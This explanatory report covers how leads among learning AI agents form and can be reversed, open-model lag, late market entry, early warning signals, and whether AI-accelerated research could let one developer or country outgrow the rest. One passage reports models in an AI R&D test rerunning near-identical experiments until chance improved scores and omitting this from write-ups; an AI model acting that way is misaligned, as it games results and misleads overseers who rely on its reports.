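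A follower may also be too weak to benefit. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) paired weak and strong agents in teams that learned together. On the OfficeQA Pro benchmark, the weak agent scored 2.7 alone and the strong one 28.5, but the best mixed team reached only 21.5. What agents learn may not last, either. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), four kinds of self-improving agent often lost their gains over 128 games.

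### Private and shared memory

If A and B kept all their notes in one place, neither could lead in experience, but sharing memory can reduce accuracy. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Systems via Decentralized Memory* (Hao, Long and Zhao, 2026) compared teams in which every agent keeps its own memory with teams that share one. Private memory had the best average accuracy in 14 of 15 combinations of model and team structure. On average, it was 8.6 percent better, in relative terms, than the best shared memory.

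The advantage was larger when agents worked together more freely. With Qwen3 models, it was 2.7 percent in teams that followed a fixed workflow and 23.1 percent in teams that organised themselves as they went. Hao and colleagues explain that agents which read the same notes start to behave alike, so the team loses the benefit of different specialists.

Their system also invents new approaches and adjusts how often it relies on memory, which could explain the result. When agents relied on stored experience alone, they still beat G-Memory, the strongest of the shared systems, in 10 of 12 cases. Most of the differences were only a few points, and the two systems also store different things, so privacy probably explains only part of the gain.

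These agents were teammates, whereas A and B compete. Sharing notes between rivals could remove A's lead and also the differences that let each agent lead in its own kind of work. Anyone who wants to force a leader to share its data should consider both effects.

### Copying a leader's outputs

A follower can learn from a leader without access to its memory. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many tasks and trains another model to produce similar ones. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues popularised the term in 2015, when they used the method to compress large models into small ones.

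In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared two ways of training the same 32-billion-parameter model. After learning by trial and error, the model solved 47 percent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest. After distillation, which trained it on examples from DeepSeek's much larger R1, it solved 72.6 percent, close to but still below R1's own 79.8 percent.

Distillation works less well for the kind of experience that A keeps in its notes. If B's owner hires A to clean a large spreadsheet, A returns a clean file. The file doesn't show that A split the spreadsheet into pieces first, or that A does so because an earlier job crashed. The owner would also have to pay for at least one job for each kind of problem. At $50 a job, covering 200 kinds would cost at least $10,000, which may still be cheaper than making the same mistakes with real clients. Copying is also harder because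 leading AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, and often hide their models' full reasoning.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or modify it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how far these models lag closed ones by taking the best open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

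The lag changes with each release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Averages are more informative for this reason. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

Open-weight models lag further behind in some abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

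The lag shows little sign of disappearing soon. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that open models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026. He doubted this result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka's figure for the same date, a lag of 93 days on a different index, suggests that Dborin was right.

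A steady lag of three months can still matter for agents that learn. *EdgeBench* found that learning speed doubled about every three months across model releases, so an agent on the best open model might learn half as fast as one on the best closed model. In the earlier growth equation, with p estimated from *EdgeBench* (−3.4), the faster learner ends up with a lasting but not runaway advantage of about 17 percent in skill.

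For many jobs, the follower only has to be good enough. A client who only needs a routine spreadsheet cleaned may not care which agent runs on the newer model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on one index and cost 60 percent as much. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge that two open models can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue.

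None of this gives B access to A's experience. A wrote its notes after the model was trained, and its owner stores them separately from the model. Even the model's own training stays largely hidden. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none came with a full account of its training data. An open model can remove the part of A's lead that comes from having a better model, but B still has to build or copy the rest. The line between model and experience is less clear if a developer trains its model on customers' records, because a later open model may then match some of what the developer learned from them.

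### Entering a market late

A latecomer also has to win clients who already have a favourite. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) simulated ten users who repeatedly chose an AI model to answer factual questions. Each user came to prefer models that had given them correct answers, but occasionally tried others. Six models competed for the first 500 questions, and a seventh joined for the next 500.

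The researchers ran this market once with Alibaba's Qwen3 as the latecomer and once with DeepSeek V3.2. The table gives each model's share of the second 500 questions, and the share it would have if users chose in proportion to test scores.

| Model | Share if present from the start (%) | Share if it joined halfway (%) | Share implied by test score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 57.8 | 36.0 | 28.9 |
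| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 13.2 |

Qwen3, the most accurate model, got a share of the questions that was 21.8 percentage points smaller when it arrived late than when it arrived early. Most of that difference went to the second-best model, Kimi K2.5, whose share rose from 15.8 percent when Qwen3 was early to 29.4 percent when it was late. DeepSeek, an average model, got almost the same share whether it arrived early or late. An early start seems to have helped only the model that was good enough to keep the users it won.

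Both latecomers still came close to the share their scores implied, or exceeded it. This is a weak test for Qwen3, because users who care about accuracy should choose the best model more often than its score alone suggests. Qwen3's test score was 1.42 times Kimi K2.5's, but as a latecomer it received only 1.22 times as many questions. Part of that shortfall is temporary, since the average includes the first rounds after Qwen3 arrived, when few users had tried it.

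With ten users and apparently one run of each market, luck could explain some of these differences. The models in this market also don't learn. If Qwen3 had improved with every question it answered, its early start would have helped it more.

*Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform designed to make late entry easier. It ranks agents partly by a credit score, which rises when they do good work for others and falls when they fail. Every agent also receives some credit regardless of its record (15 points per update by default), so even newcomers have some. In a simulation, one strong and one weak agent joined after 500 rounds. The strong one soon received more work than the mediocre agents present from the start, while the weak one received little.

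The two simulations differ in how users learn that a newcomer is good. In the market by Kim and colleagues, each user has to discover Qwen3 independently. In Holos, one good job improves a score that counts with every client. B would therefore be better off on a platform with a common rating, as long as old jobs don't weigh too heavily in it. It would also benefit from a platform with many types of job, where it could start in a niche that A has neglected.

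Nie and colleagues gave their agents fixed abilities, so the simulation shows that a better newcomer can overtake weaker incumbents. It doesn't show that a newcomer could catch up with an equally able incumbent that has learned more.

### When experience becomes a handicap

In 1993 the economists Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon explained how a leader's experience can allow a follower to overtake it. They wanted to know why Britain had overtaken the Netherlands in the eighteenth century, and why the United States and Germany later overtook Britain. In their model, a new technology arrives that will eventually be better than the old one, but at first the leader does better with the old one because of its long practice, so it doesn't switch. The follower has little experience to give up and pays lower wages, so it adopts the new technology, improves with practice, and moves ahead.

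Brezis and her colleagues gave four conditions for a follower country to leapfrog the leader. Its costs must be much lower than the leader's. The new technology must at first look unproductive to experienced producers. Experience with the old technology must help little with the new one. And the new technology must have much more room for improvement than the old.

Suppose A's experience with its usual method makes its work worth $100 a job, while B's work with the same method is worth $60. With a new method, either agent's first job is worth $70, and each later job is worth $5 more than the one before, up to $130. B gains as soon as it switches. Its first job is still worth $30 less than A's work, so B has to charge at least $30 less, which it may manage if it runs on a cheaper open model. By its eighth job with the new method, B's work is worth $105, more than A's $100.

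A could switch too. It would lose $105 over its first six jobs with the new method and earn that back by the thirteenth. In the 1993 model, producers in the leading country don't switch because each firm's practice benefits the whole industry, so no firm gets the full reward for going first. A's owner would keep that reward and should switch if they expect enough work and recognise how good the new method will become.

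The condition about experience may also not hold for AI agents, because what they learn can remain useful after a change of model or domain. A note about a client's preferences is just as useful when the agent gets a new model, and in *Hyperagents*, improvements from earlier runs helped agents in a new domain. But a leader may have outdated rules to unlearn, as the trading agents tested by Lin and colleagues did.

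A change can shrink a lead even if it makes only part of the old experience useless. Suppose A has done 200 jobs and B 100 when a software update makes 90 percent of what they learned worthless. After 50 more jobs each, they have 70 and 60 jobs' worth of useful experience, so A's lead is 17 percent. Without the update, it would have been 67 percent.

A's owner can defend its lead in a way that a Dutch shipbuilder could not, by having one copy of A serve clients with the old method while another practises the new one. This uses more computing power but loses no sales. B's best chance is therefore a new method that agents can learn only on real jobs, or one whose promise A's owner notices too late.

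## When a lead can no longer be reversed

Agent B can catch up with agent A even without a new method if somebody pays for enough practice. How much it needs depends on how many jobs the two agents have already done, so the cost rises as the market grows unless old experience goes out of date. In some models a whole population flips from one state to another and stays there, but they describe habits, beliefs and conventions, not dominance. Ecologists have looked for warning signs of such flips, but in a test on nine lakes most did no better than chance.

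### Impossible, too costly or too slow

People call a lead irreversible for different reasons. Sometimes the rules make reversal impossible, as when an agent has lost all its money in Qian's betting pool. A small rule change, such as giving that agent a single dollar, could fix this. With the advantage of 0.325 nats from the earlier example, the agent would catch up with a rival holding $100,000 after about 35 rounds.

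In other cases reversal is possible but costs more than anyone will pay, for instance because every client would have to reconnect its accounting system. Reversal can also be affordable but too slow. In the earlier example of people who mostly followed the crowd, the better option needed about 78,000 choices to overtake the worse one, so it would still be behind when a market that lasts for 10,000 choices ended.

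An experiment could apply the earlier test for lock-in by removing the cause of the lead. Suppose A seems to lead because of its notes and its track record. For a random half of the clients, a platform could give B a copy of the notes and hide both agents' track records. If A's share then falls towards half among those clients but not among the others, the notes and the record were sustaining its lead. If A's share doesn't change, A is locked in by something else, such as habit or the difficulty of switching. The platform has to decide in advance how long to wait, because a lead that shrinks by 1 percent a month may count as reversible over ten years but not over one.

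Historical records alone rarely show whether a lead can be reversed. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, looked for lakes with two stable states. One of their criteria was hysteresis, which means that a system doesn't retrace its path when conditions return to what they were. Researchers can observe this only if conditions have at least partly returned. If A's advantages have only grown, even a complete history of the market can't show whether A would keep its lead without them.

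### What it costs to draw level

Suppose A and B have done n jobs between them, and A has done a share x of these. A has the experience of xn jobs and B has the experience of (1 − x)n. To draw level, B must win

(2x − 1)·n

further jobs while A wins none. If A has done 60 of 100 jobs, B needs 20. If A has done 6,000 of 10,000, B needs 2,000. The HHI is 5,200 in both cases, so a measure of concentration can't show how hard a lead is to reverse.

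The formula gives the minimum number of jobs B needs to catch up. If B wins only 60 percent of new jobs, it gains one job on A for every five that clients post, so catching up takes 100 new jobs instead of 20. The outcome after that depends on g, the strength of feedback from past wins. If g is above 1, B has only an even chance of winning the market once it has caught up. If g is below 1, the shares of two equally good agents would even out anyway, and paying for B's practice only makes this happen sooner.

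The cost also stops growing if agents run out of things to learn. If an agent learns only from its first 3,000 jobs, B has learned everything it can by the time it has done 4,000 of 10,000 jobs. B then has no skill gap to close, though A's longer record may still attract clients.

### When the window closes

Suppose a backer has to spend $10 on discounts for each job that B wins instead of A. With 100 past jobs and a 60–40 split, reversing A's lead costs $200. If activity grows so that the total number of past jobs doubles every d months, and A's share stays the same, the cost also doubles every d months. The intervention window ends when the cost passes the budget of whoever might act, which happens after

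d × log₂(budget / present cost)

months. The table shows how long this takes if the present cost is $200.

| Past jobs double every | Budget of $10,000 | Budget of $100,000 | Budget of $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months | 27 months | 37 months |
| 6 months | 34 months | 54 months | 74 months |
| 12 months | 68 months | 108 months | 147 months |

A budget ten times as large keeps the window open for only 3.3 more doublings. Most of these windows would close within six years, which is less time than it took for the first data to reach competitors in the Google search case. If A's share also rises from 60 to 90 percent, the cost is four times as high, so the window closes two doublings earlier. The window never closes if the budget grows as fast as the market, as it might for a regulator funded by a levy on sales.

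The discount for each job need not rise as the market grows. Based on the early *EdgeBench* scores, a 60–40 split makes A about 10 percent more skilled than B whether they have done 100 jobs or 10,000. But B has to win many more jobs to catch up after 10,000 than after 100.

### How forgetting keeps the window open

With 100 jobs a week and the same 10 percent weekly loss of experience as in the earlier example, the agents' combined useful experience levels off at the equivalent of 1,000 jobs. If A holds 60 percent of it and B starts to win every job, A's share falls to 54 percent after one week and 48.6 percent after two, so B overtakes A within 200 jobs. Even if A holds all the useful experience, B overtakes it after seven weeks and 700 jobs, no matter how long the market has existed.

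Without forgetting, A and B would have 26,000 jobs' worth of experience between them after five years. B would then have to win 5,200 jobs in a row to catch up if A had done 60% of the work, and 26,000 if A had done all of it. A lead in ratings likewise stays easy to reverse when older results count for less, as they do on the job platform simulated by Chiu and colleagues.

Rapid growth weakens this protection because even recent experience adds up to a large amount. If the number of weekly jobs doubles every three months, so does the stock of useful experience. Forgetting 10 percent a week then cuts the reversal cost to about a third of what it would be without forgetting, which keeps the lead reversible for only four or five months longer.

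Forgetting also makes a rescue easier to undo. B's new experience fades as quickly as A's old experience, so B has to keep winning jobs after the discounts end. Suppose g is 2. If discounts win B every job for one week, B ends up with 46 percent of the useful experience, and A's lead then grows back. After two weeks, B has 51.4 percent and will probably go on to take the market.

### A temporary push that becomes permanent

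*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of people who can do a task on their own or with AI and tend to copy peers who earn more. A person's skill rises towards 1 with practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. People working on their own earn an amount equal to their skill, and people working with AI earn a fixed amount b.

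If skills never eroded, people would adopt AI when b rose above 1 and give it up when b fell below 1. With erosion, they still adopt it at 1, but under the standard settings they give it up only when b falls below 0.32. Someone who stops after using AI for a long time has almost no skill and earns little, so they usually go back to AI before others copy them. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for giving up AI to 0.49. The speed at which skills erode doesn't affect this threshold.

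Lambiotte then added occasional random switching and tested a temporary push toward AI use. The population began with few AI users and b at 0.6. Lambiotte temporarily raised b to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. After a push of 15 time units, AI use fell back in all 20 runs. After 16 units it stayed high in 30 percent of runs, and after 17 it stayed high in all of them. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the critical duration is about four months. It was shorter when skills eroded faster, falling to 11 units at the fastest rate tested.

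The effect clearly outlasts its cause, at least for the 400 time units that Lambiotte simulated afterward, though random fluctuations would eventually let the population escape. The model concerns habits and skills, and Lambiotte didn't fit it to data, so the four months are only an illustration.

Another of Lambiotte's results suggests that market share alone is a poor guide to whether a lead can still be reversed. Populations with the same average skill, and in which 70 percent of people used AI, ended in opposite states. The outcome depended on who had the skill, and a given amount of it counted about three times as much among non-users as among AI users. Similarly, if many of agent A's clients can still clean a spreadsheet themselves or know how to work with B, A's lead may be easier to reverse than one would expect from its market share.

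### A critical level of trust

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models how a group can lock in a false belief. In the model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown number. Each person takes noisy measurements and also listens to the AI, which bases its estimate on what the people believe. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own evidence again each time it comes back through the AI.

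Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. One trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂

If this product is above 1, the repeated evidence outgrows the new measurements and the group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it past 1. In simulations, the group's estimate approached the truth when the product was 0.9, but all 15 runs settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

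Qiu and colleagues call this irreversible, but their equations imply that the false belief is locked in only if people's trust stays above the threshold. If trust fell back below it, the inflated confidence would fade and new measurements would lead people back to the truth. If the product were first 1.1 and then 0.9, recovery would take roughly as long as the error had taken to build up.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for this loop in about 838,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models. They expected the variety of users' ideas to shrink before a belief became fixed, so a decline could serve as an early warning. On their main measure, the trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas turned downward after each of three model updates. But variety rose over the whole period among GPT-3.5 users, and Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

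### Populations that jump

In Qian's second experiment, twenty agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly chose among places numbered 0 to 15. One set of payments was highest at place 12 and fell steadily to zero at place 0, where agents received a separate bonus. Agents also earned a little for being near others. The theory being tested predicted that the agents' average position would shift smoothly as the payments changed.

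In all 72 runs, the agents bunched together. When the bonus at place 0 was larger than the top payment at place 12, every agent went to place 0 in all 24 runs. When the bonus was smaller, they nearly always gathered at or near place 12. With a bonus of 6 and a top payment of 8.4, the agents ended near place 12 in seven runs and near place 0 in one, although the runs differed only by chance.

Raising that bonus from 6 to 6.5 made no clear difference, but cutting the top payment from 8.4 to 2.4 moved all eight populations to place 0. Qian suggests that interventions in such populations either flip them or do nothing. The comparison is uneven, because the cut was twelve times as large as the rise. Some of the flipping is also unsurprising, since agents that face the same payments and can work out which choice is best will tend to make the same one.

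Qian's experiment concerns where agents choose to be, and none of them could dominate the others. It shows that luck can determine which of two outcomes occurs, but it doesn't show lock-in, because Qian didn't let a population settle and then restore the original payments.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) directly measured how hard it is to reverse one kind of lead. Agents in pairs each chose a letter, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Once a population of 24 or 48 agents had settled on one letter, the researchers added agents that always chose another.

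The share of such agents needed to convert the rest ranged from 2 percent with one model to 67 percent with another. It also depended on which letter the population already used. In populations running on Llama 3.1, the agents abandoned one letter on their own. A comparable experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 percent.

In a follow-up, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that making a change can take far fewer agents than undoing it. In one case 3 percent of agents could replace one word with another, but changing it back took more than 63 percent. For some pairs of words, no group of any size could restore the old one. In large populations the threshold settles at a fixed percentage, so the number of agents needed grows with the population, much as a lead becomes harder to reverse as past jobs accumulate. When a push stopped too early and a third word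 was available, that word took over instead in 3 to 13 percent of cases.

These words all earned the same reward, so no agent gained an advantage when its word won. The agents also remembered only their last three exchanges. Thresholds differed greatly between models, so a reversal that is impossible with one model might be possible with another. That gives some reason for hope about AI agents in general, because their owners often replace the underlying models.

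### Slower recovery as a warning sign

A system that is close to a tipping point often recovers more slowly from small shocks, which scientists call critical slowing down. The forgetting market shows why. Suppose A and B are equally good and A's share of useful experience is slightly above half. After a week, 90 percent of the excess remains from old experience, and new jobs add 10 percent of g times the excess. Each week therefore multiplies A's excess share by

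0.9 + 0.1·g

The excess halves in about 14 weeks when g = 0.5 and in 69 weeks when g = 0.9. When g = 1, it doesn't shrink. A platform could track this slowdown by measuring how long shares take to return to normal after an outage. Even without a visible shock, as g approaches 1, each week's shares would become more like the previous week's (higher autocorrelation), and random swings would last longer and add up (higher variance).

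This sign can show that g is approaching 1, but not that the reversal cost is about to exceed someone's budget, because that can happen while g stays the same. Sudden shocks and chance jumps also needn't produce slowing.

The sign also takes a lot of data to detect. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, simulated honeybee colonies heading toward collapse. A year of data gave no reliable signal, and even frequent measurements needed about 1,600 days. They then studied ten real hives, five of which collapsed. When they compared a randomly chosen collapsing hive with a randomly chosen surviving one, the rise in variance was stronger in the collapsing hive 32 or 53 percent of the time, depending on how often they sampled the sensor readings, where chance would give 50 percent. Rising autocorrelation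 scored 48 or 38 percent, and a fall in average temperature did a little better, at 57 or 66 percent. Ten hives are too few for precise figures, but variance and autocorrelation clearly didn't do well.

### False alarms

A detector can catch nearly every real change by signalling one most of the time. In the lake study, one version of a machine-learning detector identified 92 percent of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but correctly ruled out a transition in only 20 percent of the others. Another version, trained on rescaled data, identified only 12 percent of the series heading for a transition and correctly ruled one out in 77 percent of the others.

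Stricter rules for early warning signals can reduce false alarms. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* reports that a loose threshold gave false alarms in more than half of cases, while a strict one gave them in about 10 percent and still detected up to 65 percent of collapses. *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems* describes simulations of cod stocks in which a signal had to last at least two years to count. This rule detected up to 83 percent of recoveries, with false alarms in 7 percent of the other simulations.

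If lock-in is rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces many wrong alarms. The last column of the table assumes that one market in ten is about to lock in and that the detectors would work as well on markets as they did in these tests.

| Source | Real changes caught | False alarms | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues, first detector | 92% | 80% | 11% |
| *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, strict threshold | Up to 65% | About 10% | Up to 42% |
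| *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, lasting signals | Up to 83% | 7% | Up to 57% |

An alarm from the lake detector would barely change the odds from their initial 10 percent. Alarms from the other two detectors could justify a modest precaution, such as collecting better data, but a forced break-up would be hard to justify.

Warning signs sometimes work. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes an experiment in which researchers gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake, and both variance and autocorrelation rose before the lake changed state. But *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with several interacting variables, which would include most markets, the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. Researchers can tune a detector on past cases, but it may then fail on future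 ones (*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, 2025). There are also hardly any past cases involving AI agents to tune it on.

### Falling rank mobility

Agents may change rank less often because the leader is getting harder to dislodge, but this also happens when clients choose at random. Rankings by total jobs settle down in almost any market as it ages, as shares do in an urn model. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signs although they have no tipping point.

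Ranking agents by the jobs they won in the past month avoids this problem. But a stable monthly ranking could still mean only that some agents are better than others, in which case a better newcomer might easily overtake the leaders.

Measuring the reversal cost directly would be more reliable. Every three months, a platform could offer a random sample of clients a discount to try B, and record how much it had to spend before they kept hiring B at full price. If the estimated cost for the whole market were $5,000 and had been doubling every quarter, someone with $40,000 to spend would have about nine months left to reverse the lead.

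## Whether one AI developer or country could outgrow the rest

On a job platform, a backer with enough money can reverse agent A's lead. If the leader is the world's largest economy, there may be no such backer. Some researchers therefore worry that the country or company with the best AI could grow until it produced nearly everything, and then stay there. AI already speeds up AI research, and a lead of a few months would matter much more if progress became much faster. But the leading developers are close together today, and a leader would have to keep others from copying its technology, which is hard while selling it to them.

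### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone has such an advantage if their technology and other strengths would let them achieve "complete world domination". A government could have this advantage and never use it. Dominating a market falls far short of it. Google, for example, handles 90 percent of web searches but is still subject to court orders.

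The argument that AI could give someone this advantage has three premises:

- AI speeds up AI research, so better AI brings faster progress.
- The leading developer gains most from this, because it has the best AI to do its research.
- Rivals can't copy the leader's advances, or stop it, before the gap becomes decisive.

Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. AI might speed up every developer equally, or a leader might pull far ahead and then lose its secrets to spies. Even a huge gap in wealth might not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons.

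### How months turn into multiples

If a follower is L months behind on the same path, and capability doubles every d months, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 4,096 times |

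When progress is faster, the same head start produces a larger gap in capability, but the gap shrinks again when progress slows. Suppose capability doubles every month until the leader reaches a ceiling. A follower three months behind would then have an eighth of the leader's capability, rising to a quarter a month later, and would catch up after three months. The leader would have to use its advantage to do something lasting in that time. Being eight times as capable at research also doesn't give a country eight times as many factories or soldiers.

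Two economies that grow at the same percentage rate stay in the same ratio to each other, as in the earlier growth equation with p = 1. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the example of US output staying eight times as large as Britain's. To outgrow the others, a leader must grow at a higher percentage rate, either because it has a lasting advantage or because growth speeds up with size (p above 1).

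### Returns to AI research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, ask whether AI research could speed itself up without additional chips. Better AI does research faster, but each further improvement is harder to find. The outcome depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research done so far doubles.

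If AI does all the research, progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. At r = 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much research as the one before. But the AI is now working twice as fast, so the doubling takes 0.89 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

Eth and Davidson conclude from past algorithmic improvement that the self-improvement loop could overcome diminishing returns. A follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives about a 60 percent chance that such a loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

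The main objection is that researchers need chips for experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a formula in which research effort is proportional to chips^(2/3) × labour^(1/3). Doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips raises research effort by only 26 percent. With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency would take 1.41 times as long as the last, instead of 0.89 times if research effort depended on labour alone. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 3.

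Eth and Davidson find possible ways around both this bottleneck and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. Choosing better experiments, for example, reduces the number of chips needed.

### Can AI do the research?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, each model designed experiments, which the same coding agent ran on a single chip for up to 40 hours, and interpreted the results. At least two human experts worked on each task under the same conditions. Compared with the best expert on each task, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

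In the formula above, using chips 2.3 times as efficiently raises research effort by 74 percent. This substantially weakens the objection about chips if the efficiency gain carries over from one chip to the thousands that a leading developer uses.

There are two reasons to doubt that it fully does. First, the models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of their final results is improving more steadily. Second, the tasks had clear, quick scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, though four tasks are too few to be sure.

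The 540 model submissions that were classified contained no component new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks may not have required one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups barely mentioned this or left it out. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training still couldn't match it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea, not just finding one.

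AI seems to be very good at improving a score it can check quickly, but much weaker at inventing methods. It could still speed up a laboratory a great deal, because much research consists of improving such scores.

The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much its AI research and development had accelerated. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and that METR guesses AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

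A runaway loop would require the rate of progress to keep rising, not just double, and work that still needs people limits how far it can rise. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that agents working on their own complete 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. If AI did 46 percent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1.9 times as fast, which matches METR's figure only by coincidence. At 90 percent, research would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent, a hundred times. Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes only when AI can do nearly everything.

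Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks that point could be less than a year away. Mowshowitz extends the current trend, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. The forecast assumes that the last tenth of the work is not much harder to automate than the rest, but the test by Epoch AI suggests it may be.

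### Who gains from faster research

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved at 1.9 times the old rate, but the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If Anthropic did progress at 1.9 times the old rate and a rival at 1.4 times, Anthropic's lead would grow by about four months each year. But METR also considers less dramatic explanations, such as Anthropic's earlier scores having been too low.

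Public rankings don't show any developer far ahead of the others. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with Google close behind. Anthropic set a new record in November. The gap could be larger among unreleased models, since a developer can use its best model for research months before selling it.

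The gap in chips between countries is much wider. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent. Under the research formula above, the United States would have nearly four times China's research effort if both had equal labour. Yet in early December, the best open model, which is Chinese, was only about three months behind the best closed models on the index that Raschka used. In cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the gap at six to seven months. So far, a sevenfold advantage in chips has not produced a large lead in capability, probably in part because Chinese developers can learn from American work.

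### Outgrowing the world economy

Davidson's argument about countries begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental and physical work that people do, with robots for the physical part. An economy could then spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output. The larger an economy became, the faster it would grow. In his simplest version, output follows

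Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k sets the speed. This is the case p = 2 of the growth equation. The table starts with a leader that produces 60 percent of world output and grows at 6 percent a year, and treats all other countries as one economy.

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share | Leader's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
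| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |

Little changes for ten years, and most of the gap opens in the last few years. The leader passes 90 percent only when its output is doubling in less than nine months. No economy has ever grown that fast, and Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded freely with each other, they would form a larger economy and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks the United States could pass half without allies. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of US output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share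 would be 73 percent.

Such a country would still depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips by itself. Davidson considers a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere by two-thirds. An economy that doubles every year would need 19 months to recover, and one that doubles every month would need less than seven weeks. At those speeds, a leader might accept the loss, or threaten to end trade to get better terms. But a leader that relied on one foreign supplier of chipmaking machines could lose more than its rivals.

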